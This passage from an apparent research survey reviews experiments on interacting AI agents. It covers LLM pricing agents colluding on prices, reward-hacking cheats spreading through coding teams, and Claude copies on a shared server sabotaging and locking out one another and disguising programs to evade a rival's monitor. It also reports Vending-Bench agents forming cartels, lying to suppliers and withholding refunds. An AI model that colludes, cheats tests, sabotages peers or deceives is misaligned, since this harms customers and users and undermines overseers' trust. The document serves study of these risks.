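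The results for the mixed markets are less certain than those for single models. After Lee corrected for the number of mixtures tested, only the drop in the market with one of each model remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests. Lee also used a single prompt and the cheapest version of each model, and expects the ranking of models to change.

How a company sets up its agent matters as well. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. The competitive price there is close to cost. They compared two ways of using a language model:

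- The agent sees the full list of recent prices, including its competitor's, and sets one price every round. Two such agents kept prices high.
- The agent sees a summary of past results and chooses a probability for each possible price. A program then draws prices from these probabilities for the next 25 rounds. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price.

The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. Still, it means an auditor who checks only the model and its prompt could miss the cause of high prices. Checking the agent's stated reasoning isn't reliable either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that the one whose explanations best matched the structure of its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

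Bichler and colleagues also tested every pairing of seven conventional learning algorithms. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices. When UCB played itself, prices stayed near the maximum. The collusion that Calvano and colleagues found is therefore not typical of learning algorithms, at least in this harsher market.

### More sellers, and sellers that differ

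Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ in patience, information or technology. The sellers were agents running an open-weight DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, and each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The researchers told patient agents to value future profits highly and short-sighted agents to consider only the current round.

| Sellers | Price | Above \$1.47 |
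|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | \$1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | \$1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | \$1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one small model | \$1.78 | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | \$1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | \$2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | \$1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | \$1.51 | 3% |

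The first two differences weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices never settled in the pairing with Q-learning or in the five-seller market, so the prices given for those two are averages of the lowest price in the final round.

The figures for larger markets understate how much customers overpaid. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with \$1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price should be lower with more sellers. With four sellers and the same demand formula, it is \$1.33, so \$1.63 is about 23% too high. With five, it is about \$1.31, so \$1.51 is about 15% too high. Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

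Keppo and colleagues conclude that policies promoting a variety of algorithms could help prevent collusion, but other results make this doubtful as a general rule. In Lee's experiment, adding Gemini agents to a DeepSeek market raised prices. Lee also cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers used different pricing algorithms. The effect of variety seems to depend on which agents interact, so a regulator would need to test the combinations actually used in a market.

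### What sellers do when they can talk

The experiments above did not allow sellers to message each other. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

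Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimum prices, because sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price when they compete, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. In Lee's experiment, sellers in markets that settled usually charged the same price to the cent, and some of those markets settled near the competitive price.

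Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models could each sell several products. The firms came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages.

### Traders who hold back

Traders with private information face a problem much like the two shops'. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at \$100 is worth \$110, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by \$1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 2,500 shares, the price rises to \$105 and each gains \$12,500. But each could gain more by buying extra shares while the other still buys 2,500. In equilibrium, each buys about 3,333 shares, the price rises to \$106.67, and each gains only about \$11,100.

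Dou, Goldstein and Ji trained AI speculators by reinforcement learning in a simulated market. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the speculators learned to trade less aggressively without communicating, and earned more than they would have by competing. This hurts other investors, because prices reflect less of what the speculators know and trading becomes more expensive.

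The speculators reached this result in two ways. One is the threat of punishment, as in the pricing example. It works only if prices are not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage is not too large. The other is a shared bias in the learning programs, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity." For example, a program might try buying aggressively, lose money through bad luck, and never try it again. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously without any threat of punishment. This can happen even in efficient markets, where punishment fails.

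Later work adds planning. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes speculators that consider how their current trades will affect later opportunities. Some of the other investors in the simulated market are feedback traders, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The speculators exploit them as follows:

1. The speculators buy heavily at the same time, which raises the price.
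2. The feedback traders see the rise and buy too, and a bubble forms.
3. The speculators sell to them at the inflated price.

The speculators can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and buying. Both versions are hard to coordinate. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, the speculators have little means of punishing one that stopped cooperating. Programs trained with planning modules still found strategies that overcame these obstacles, using past price movements as triggers. When feedback trading was strong, the speculators made the market much more fragile. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) describes this research as joint work by Dou and Goldstein.

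Bubbles can form without coordinated manipulation. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders in simulated markets showed human investors' habits of thought and created bubbles, and that changing their prompts changed this behaviour.

### Automated advisers that sell at the same time

An adviser that protects one client by selling in a falling market can harm everyone if thousands of other advisers do the same. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI advisers that manage portfolios of shares in 20 large American companies. Half the clients had a rule to sell when prices became more volatile, and 30% had a rule to halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. Kohli drew the underlying share returns from real data for 1990–2022 and measured how far the advisers' own trades pushed the market down over five days.

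When the advisers managed 1% of the market, the extra fall was at least 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Advisers that checked portfolios every day and traded immediately caused falls roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as advisers with the same opinions that reviewed each client once a month on different days.

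These falls were no larger when many clients relied on the same AI model. A model's opinions mostly led clients to sell one share and buy another, whereas the selling rules took money out of the market. The countermeasures that worked therefore changed the timing and size of trades. The table shows their effects when advisers managed 5% of the market.

| Countermeasure | Change in the extra fall |
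|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten model providers | No change |
| Add a lot of random noise to each adviser's opinions | +12% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limit the advisers' total trading on days when it is heavy | −35% |
| Give clients' selling rules different settings | −52% |
| Combine the last three measures | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, while the noise cost them over 2% a year. Varying the settings worked best for selling rules based on volatility, and slower trading worked best for those based on losses.

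Kohli also replayed past crises with advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers would have made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. But they would have made the 2008 decline slightly shallower, because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

The finding about shared models depends on how Kohli built the advisers. They are simple programs whose selling rules are the same whichever AI provider a client uses, so switching providers can't make the rules less alike. If real advisers used a language model to decide when to sell, clients of the same model might all leave the market together. Kohli's test of a faulty model gives some support to this. The market fell by 1.05% when a provider serving 80% of clients became wrongly pessimistic for five days, but by only 0.19% when the provider served 10%.

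### Buyers with agents of their own

The pricing experiments represent customers only by a demand formula. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market in which both customers and businesses have language-model agents. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, may negotiate, and completes a purchase. Researchers can measure how much customers benefit and whether sellers can manipulate customers' agents.

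Microsoft's researchers found that customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. This rewards sellers for answering quickly rather than offering a better product or price. A bias like this can also harm customers without any agreement between businesses. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso, in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the shopping agents' biases.

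### What simulated markets leave out

The pricing experiments keep the number of sellers fixed. In a real market, high profits attract new sellers, who may lower prices. The results for four and five sellers suggest new sellers would help, but an entrant that uses the same kind of agent may join the collusion. Lee's four Claude agents captured most of a monopolist's extra profit.

The customers in these experiments also never learn. Real customers may remember which shop overcharged them and stay away, which would make high prices less profitable. Shopping agents that compare every price would make undercutting more rewarding, since more customers would notice the lower price. But if competitors' agents could monitor prices as easily, they could punish undercutting sooner.

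The agents face no legal risk. A violation of competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, so a company would probably be at more legal risk if its agent wrote down minimum prices than if it matched public ones. Telling agents to obey the law may not be enough to prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it. A company also can't rely on asking a model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment.

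Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple. They repeated the experiment with random changes in demand, with products of unequal quality and with the newer GPT-5.2, and prices still rose above the competitive level. They also argue that real markets could be worse, because their agents had no way to communicate except through prices. Keppo and colleagues defend laboratory work because companies have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, so there is little public data, and because an experiment can change one condition at a time. Kohli's model leaves out traders who would anticipate the advisers' sales. These traders might steady the market by buying, or make the fall worse by selling first.

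## Experiments on how agents influence and inform one another

Like pricing agents, agents with other jobs can change each other's behaviour by example and each other's beliefs by what they say. Researchers have tested whether bad behaviour and false claims spread through groups of agents, and whether true information spreads as well as it should.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Coding agents often check their work by running tests. If a test's expected answer is wrong, correct code fails, and an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that detects the test and returns that answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

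Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used programming problems with one faulty test to find out whether cheating spreads. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. A typical trial worked as follows:

1. The agent's instructions forbade it to write code for particular test inputs, and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task properly.
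2. The agent could open a record of its teammates' code. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.
3. The agent submitted its own code, and Vaid checked whether it had broken the rule to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example had a large effect on three OpenAI models, as the table shows.

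| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

GPT-5.6-luna agents often cheated without an example to follow. In live teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 cheated.

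Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected in the record. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

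One explanation is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, and changing only the label changed how many of them cheated. But agents can also learn a working method from a cheat, whatever its label. Because honest code always fails the faulty test, a rejected cheat may be the only working solution an agent has seen. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

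The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% versus 32%).

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the record accepted a cheat than after. When a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had accepted it.

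### How far cheating spreads

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

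Some of these agents cheated without copying. In the first round, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen its code, and they made up at most 3% of the agents Vaid was measuring. Honest failures may have prompted the others to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although none had seen an example of cheating. Cheating also depended on the task, since no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem.

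These results fit the view in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that an agent may be unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut but likely to follow one it receives as another agent's established plan. Anderson reports similar reasoning in the Hugging Face incident, a real cyberattack in which an OpenAI agent gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

### Cheats that pass between developers' models

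Vaid's live teams and networks all ran on GPT-5.6-luna. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheating can pass between models from different developers. Their training led small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google to exploit loopholes in a grading system. They then gave code from these models to 14 other models as examples. The examples came from other tasks, so a model could copy the method but not the answer.

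The table shows how often five of the models cheated after seeing ten examples.

| Model that saw the examples | Examples from Alibaba's Qwen model | Examples from Google's Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models cheated and the Claude model didn't, whereas here GPT-5.5 resisted and an earlier Claude model cheated most. The studies used different models and different kinds of cheat, so they don't support a ranking of developers. GPT-5.5 still cheated in about a quarter of cases with the Qwen examples when its first attempt failed and it could revise its code using the error report.

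Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents learn from one another's passing code. If cheats are rare, the share of passing code that cheats is multiplied at each step by roughly

$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples each agent sees, $\theta$ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one example is a cheat, and $u$ is the chance that it solves the task when none is. Suppose each agent sees five examples and $\theta$ is 0.1. If agents can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, $R$ is 0.625 and cheating dies out. If they can solve only 40%, $R$ is 1.25 and cheating spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

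The experiments fit this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains of agents after the original cheater had left, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased. The comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive along those chains.

Separate AI code reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through if they knew the code had passed its tests. Even reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions.

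### Ideas that spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents, and found this kind of bad influence much easier to stop. To find persuasive versions, they had a language model revise the ideas repeatedly and kept those that spread best.

In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an ideology by private message. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Calls for AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among agents running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

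In another experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some ideas survived ten meetings, though many changed as agents reworded them. Agents with a task were less likely to pass an idea on, mostly because the task distracted them. When the researchers moved the experiment to a simulated social network, the same method produced no ideas that spread.

The simplest and most effective defence was a short paragraph in agents' instructions warning them about ideas that promote their own spread. It stopped the spread completely, and it still worked when the researchers tried to develop ideas that could overcome it. Some warned agents even persuaded the agent that had contacted them to give up the idea.

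Vaid's agents also had a written rule, and most of those that saw an accepted cheat broke it. Several differences in design could explain why:

- **Usefulness:** The cheat was the only way to pass the agent's own tests. The ideas had nothing to do with the agents' tasks and had to compete with them.
- **Effort:** The shared record showed the cheat to every teammate automatically. An idea spread only if each new agent chose to pass it on.
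- **Approval:** An automated check accepted the cheat, but nothing endorsed the ideas.
- **Timing:** Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents before they met the idea. Vaid's least effective warnings came after the cheat had been accepted.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In Vaid's experiments with unlabelled code, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and only 2 after two warnings. Early warnings worked in both studies, but the difficult case is a useful shortcut that the system has already approved.

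*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents became more anti-social just by interacting with other agents, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

### Instructions and hidden signals

A language model receives both its user's instructions and other agents' messages as text, so it may obey a command in a message as if the command came from its principal. This matters most when agents have different levels of access, because an outsider who can reach only a public-facing agent might use it to influence agents with more authority. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which malicious instructions passed between collaborating agents. In their own experiments, agents were more careful when told that messages came from a social network.

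Agents can also influence each other in ways that a person reading their messages would not notice. They may deliberately hide information, or one agent may shift another's dispositions without either noticing. Weckbecker and colleagues studied this second effect, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues. Anderson considers the second effect much harder to filter or monitor than openly persuasive messages. He also warns that penalising agents when a monitor catches them may teach them to hide their coordination better.

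### Organisations that leave out objectors

A group can behave badly even if no agent sets out to influence the others. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with groups whose members had different roles and a common goal. Each comparison used the same model for all agents.

The 12 tasks set business goals against ethics. In ten, an AI consultancy advised a client on a problem based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two involved writing software to recommend news articles and to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

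With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers judged mostly by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the groups' consultancy proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

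The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow parts, and an agent calculating costs or searching the web rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Agents that objected had little effect, because their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation even though it had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

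With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and groups fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT models showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in groups. Groups of agents are therefore not always less ethical than their members, but testing the members alone can miss cases where they are.

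### One lying scout

In Shen and colleagues' groups, objectors made true points that the others ignored. Agents can also believe others too readily. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped, but one scout lied at a fixed rate. The Claude agent was not told that a scout might be unreliable.

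Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on one route and 50 km/h on another. Two honest scouts report 60 for the faster route, and a third scout lies and reports 20. A listener that trusts all three equally averages the reports to about 47 and takes the slower route, but one that notices the contradiction can ignore the liar now and in later decisions.

Newer models did this better. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. *Under the Influence* (2026) offers an explanation for these failures. In its experiments, models could judge the quality of an adviser's plan but trusted the adviser anyway.

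### Facts that only one agent has

Anthropic's other experiment on beliefs tested whether a group can use facts that its members hold separately. An evacuation problem from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, shows how such a task works. Four agents must send people to a hill, to a town through a tunnel, or to a city across a bridge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, so the hill looks like the worst choice. But each agent also knows something the others don't:

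- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

The agents must combine these facts to work out that the bridge and the tunnel are ruled out and that people can still drive up the hill.

In Anthropic's version, four Claude agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of trials. Groups running on the other Claude models did so in only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These groups did worse than the 50% expected from a single coin toss because the evidence they shared pointed to the wrong answer.

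Li and colleagues found a similar gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. All agents in a group ran on the same model. Groups averaged 30% accuracy, compared with 81% for single agents that had all the facts. Larger groups did not help. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

A group can fail at these tasks because agents don't share their facts or because the others don't believe them. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues made every agent share all its facts at the start. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these agents could use the facts once they had them. A less strict rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, raised accuracy to 80% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for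 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Opus 5 agents in the clinic experiment had trouble using information as well as sharing it. They often had all the facts about an urgent patient and still failed to act on them.

### Why more suspicion is not enough

The lying scout and the agent with a decisive private fact can look alike to a listener, because each is alone in disagreeing with the rest of the group. A more suspicious listener would discount both, so it would choose better routes but make worse decisions about evacuations. Anthropic concludes that just making listeners more or less suspicious will fix one failure and worsen the other.

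*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured this trade-off in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, and again after being told that several other models all disagreed with it. The researchers wrote the other models' answers themselves. They counted how often a model kept a right answer when the others were wrong, and how often it gave up a wrong answer when the others were right.

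On a general-knowledge test, models abandoned 23% of their correct answers when a group unanimously gave a wrong answer. The most effective published remedy raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. The remedy is therefore worth using only if an agent expects cases where it is right and the group is wrong to be almost twice as common as cases where it is wrong and the group is right.

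Having models reason step by step before answering improved both measures. They kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections, but only in subjects where they could work out the answer. On hard science and pure recall questions, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other methods.

A listener that can't check the answer may still be able to ask who else could have known it. The lying scout contradicts others who saw the same road, but no one else has any information that could conflict with what the other agent knows about the dam. A listener that treats these cases differently can be suspicious of the scout without ignoring the information about the dam.

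Adding a sceptic to a group of agents can raise or lower the group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agents had already been sharing information well.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that it was easier to keep a belief out of a population of agents than to remove it once it was established. Giving agents a suitable prior belief could stop them from accepting a claim at all, which protects them if the claim is false but is harmful if it is true.

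Trust may also depend on who made an agent. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models wrong answers from seven supposed peers. Models adopted the wrong answer 13% of the time when the peers were unlabeled, 7% when they were labeled as GPT models, and 16% when they were labeled as the model's own family. The increase from 13% to 16% was not statistically significant. The peers were only labels on prepared answers, so the experiment doesn't show how agents from different developers behave in a live discussion.

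Models discounted a wrong majority even more when the labels divided the peers into meaningless blue and green groups, so the effect is not a sign of better judgement. Adding a peer who gave the right answer could also make models more likely to follow the majority. Averaged over several kinds of label, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 17% of the time, and 21% of the time when a peer from the other group gave the right answer. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

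## Experiments on agents with opposed goals

Agents on a team with a shared goal can still fail by ignoring each other's information or copying each other's cheating. Other experiments give agents instructions that can't all succeed, or make them compete for the same customers. The agents may then fight or make a deal, which they may later break.

### Three copies of one model on one server

Anthropic designed one of its August 2026 experiments after seeing similar behaviour in real use of its models. Each episode worked as follows:

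1. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a backend, the part of an application that users don't see, written in Python.
2. Each copy had instructions to convert the backend to a different programming language.
3. At first, none of the copies knew about the others.
4. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

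With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped the others' work. They also disguised their own programs. For example, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

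Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** One agent locks the others out, for instance by revoking their access.
- **Passivity:** All but one of the agents refuse to take any further part.
- **Truce:** All the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Unsettled:** The conflict is still going on when the time runs out.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

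Truces often came after the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in notes they left with the code, removed their sabotage programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

However, in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent that was considering a lockout called it "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable. The 98% figure therefore measures how well Mythos 5 agents end conflicts, not how safely they behave before that. A company that relied on the server could still lose access temporarily.

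### Whose instructions survive a truce

The three instructions are incompatible, so at most one user can get what they asked for. The outcomes differ in who chooses that user.

| Outcome | Users who can get their conversion | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One | The agent that locks the others out |
| Passivity | One | The agent that keeps going |
| Truce in which all stand down | None until someone decides | A human, if the agents ask one |
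| Truce with a contest | One | The agents together |
| Unsettled | Probably none | Nobody |

A test that counted only completed instructions would rank a lockout above a truce in which every agent stops and asks its user. But a user would probably prefer a delay to having their agent sabotage a colleague's work. The user may not know that their colleagues' instructions conflict with their own, and stopping gives all three users a chance to find out.

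The contest is harder to defend. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the performance of each language's version and let the winner take over the backend. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

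The contest ended the conflict without further sabotage, and the losing agents kept their word. But a user may have chosen TypeScript because their team already knew it, and a speed test doesn't measure that. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that a truce between agents can still leave their users worse off. The agents could have avoided this by sending the contest results to their users as a recommendation.

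Clearer instructions might prevent the conflict. In the release-queue experiment, teams did much better once they knew the release manager's priorities. A rule about whose instructions come first might help here too, if the users share a manager who can set one. Users from different companies would have to agree on the rule themselves.

### Rival vending machines

The agents on the server had no reason to keep fighting once they understood the conflict, but business rivals have a continuing reason to take advantage of each other. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well a model can run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with \$500, negotiates with suppliers by email, manages its stock and sets prices. Its score is the money it has at the end.

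In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting is more tempting than in the two-shop market described earlier.

The table shows five rounds of the Arena from 2026.

| Round | Models | Result | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
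| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | – | Opus 4.6 organised one |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 came last | Opus 4.8 took part in some |
| June | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 came last | Fable 5 started all of them |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | About \$7,400, \$7,000 and \$3,200 | All three agreed on a minimum price, then Sol and Opus 5 undercut it |
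| September | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | \$10,530, \$8,094 and \$7,930 | None |

Futurism reported on the cartel that Opus 4.6 formed in February. According to Claude World, the model recruited all three of its competitors. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It told one supplier that it bought only from them, although it had been ordering from others, and got a 40% discount. In its review of the year, it listed not paying refunds as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

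Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly. These three models' dishonest or coercive tactics included forming cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

Opus 4.8 had given up all of these except price-fixing, which it did less often. In one case, it wondered whether someone might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices.

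In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported five games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from someone else. In one game, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

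In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, this is only moderate evidence of a difference. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But this doesn't fully explain the gap, because Fable 5 tried to coordinate in more than double the share of its emails.

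### A price agreement that lasted until the first cheat

The July round shows what can happen when agents from three developers make a deal that nobody enforces. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were. They could report each other to a simulated management, which acknowledged the reports but never acted on them. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian news report, describes one deal:

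1. All three agents paid \$1.50 for a bottle of water. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than \$2.15, and the others agreed.
2. Sol then lowered its own price to \$2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.
3. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, but told it that it would not report what it considered competition rather than fraud.
4. Opus 5 cut its price to \$2.14 as well. Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5.

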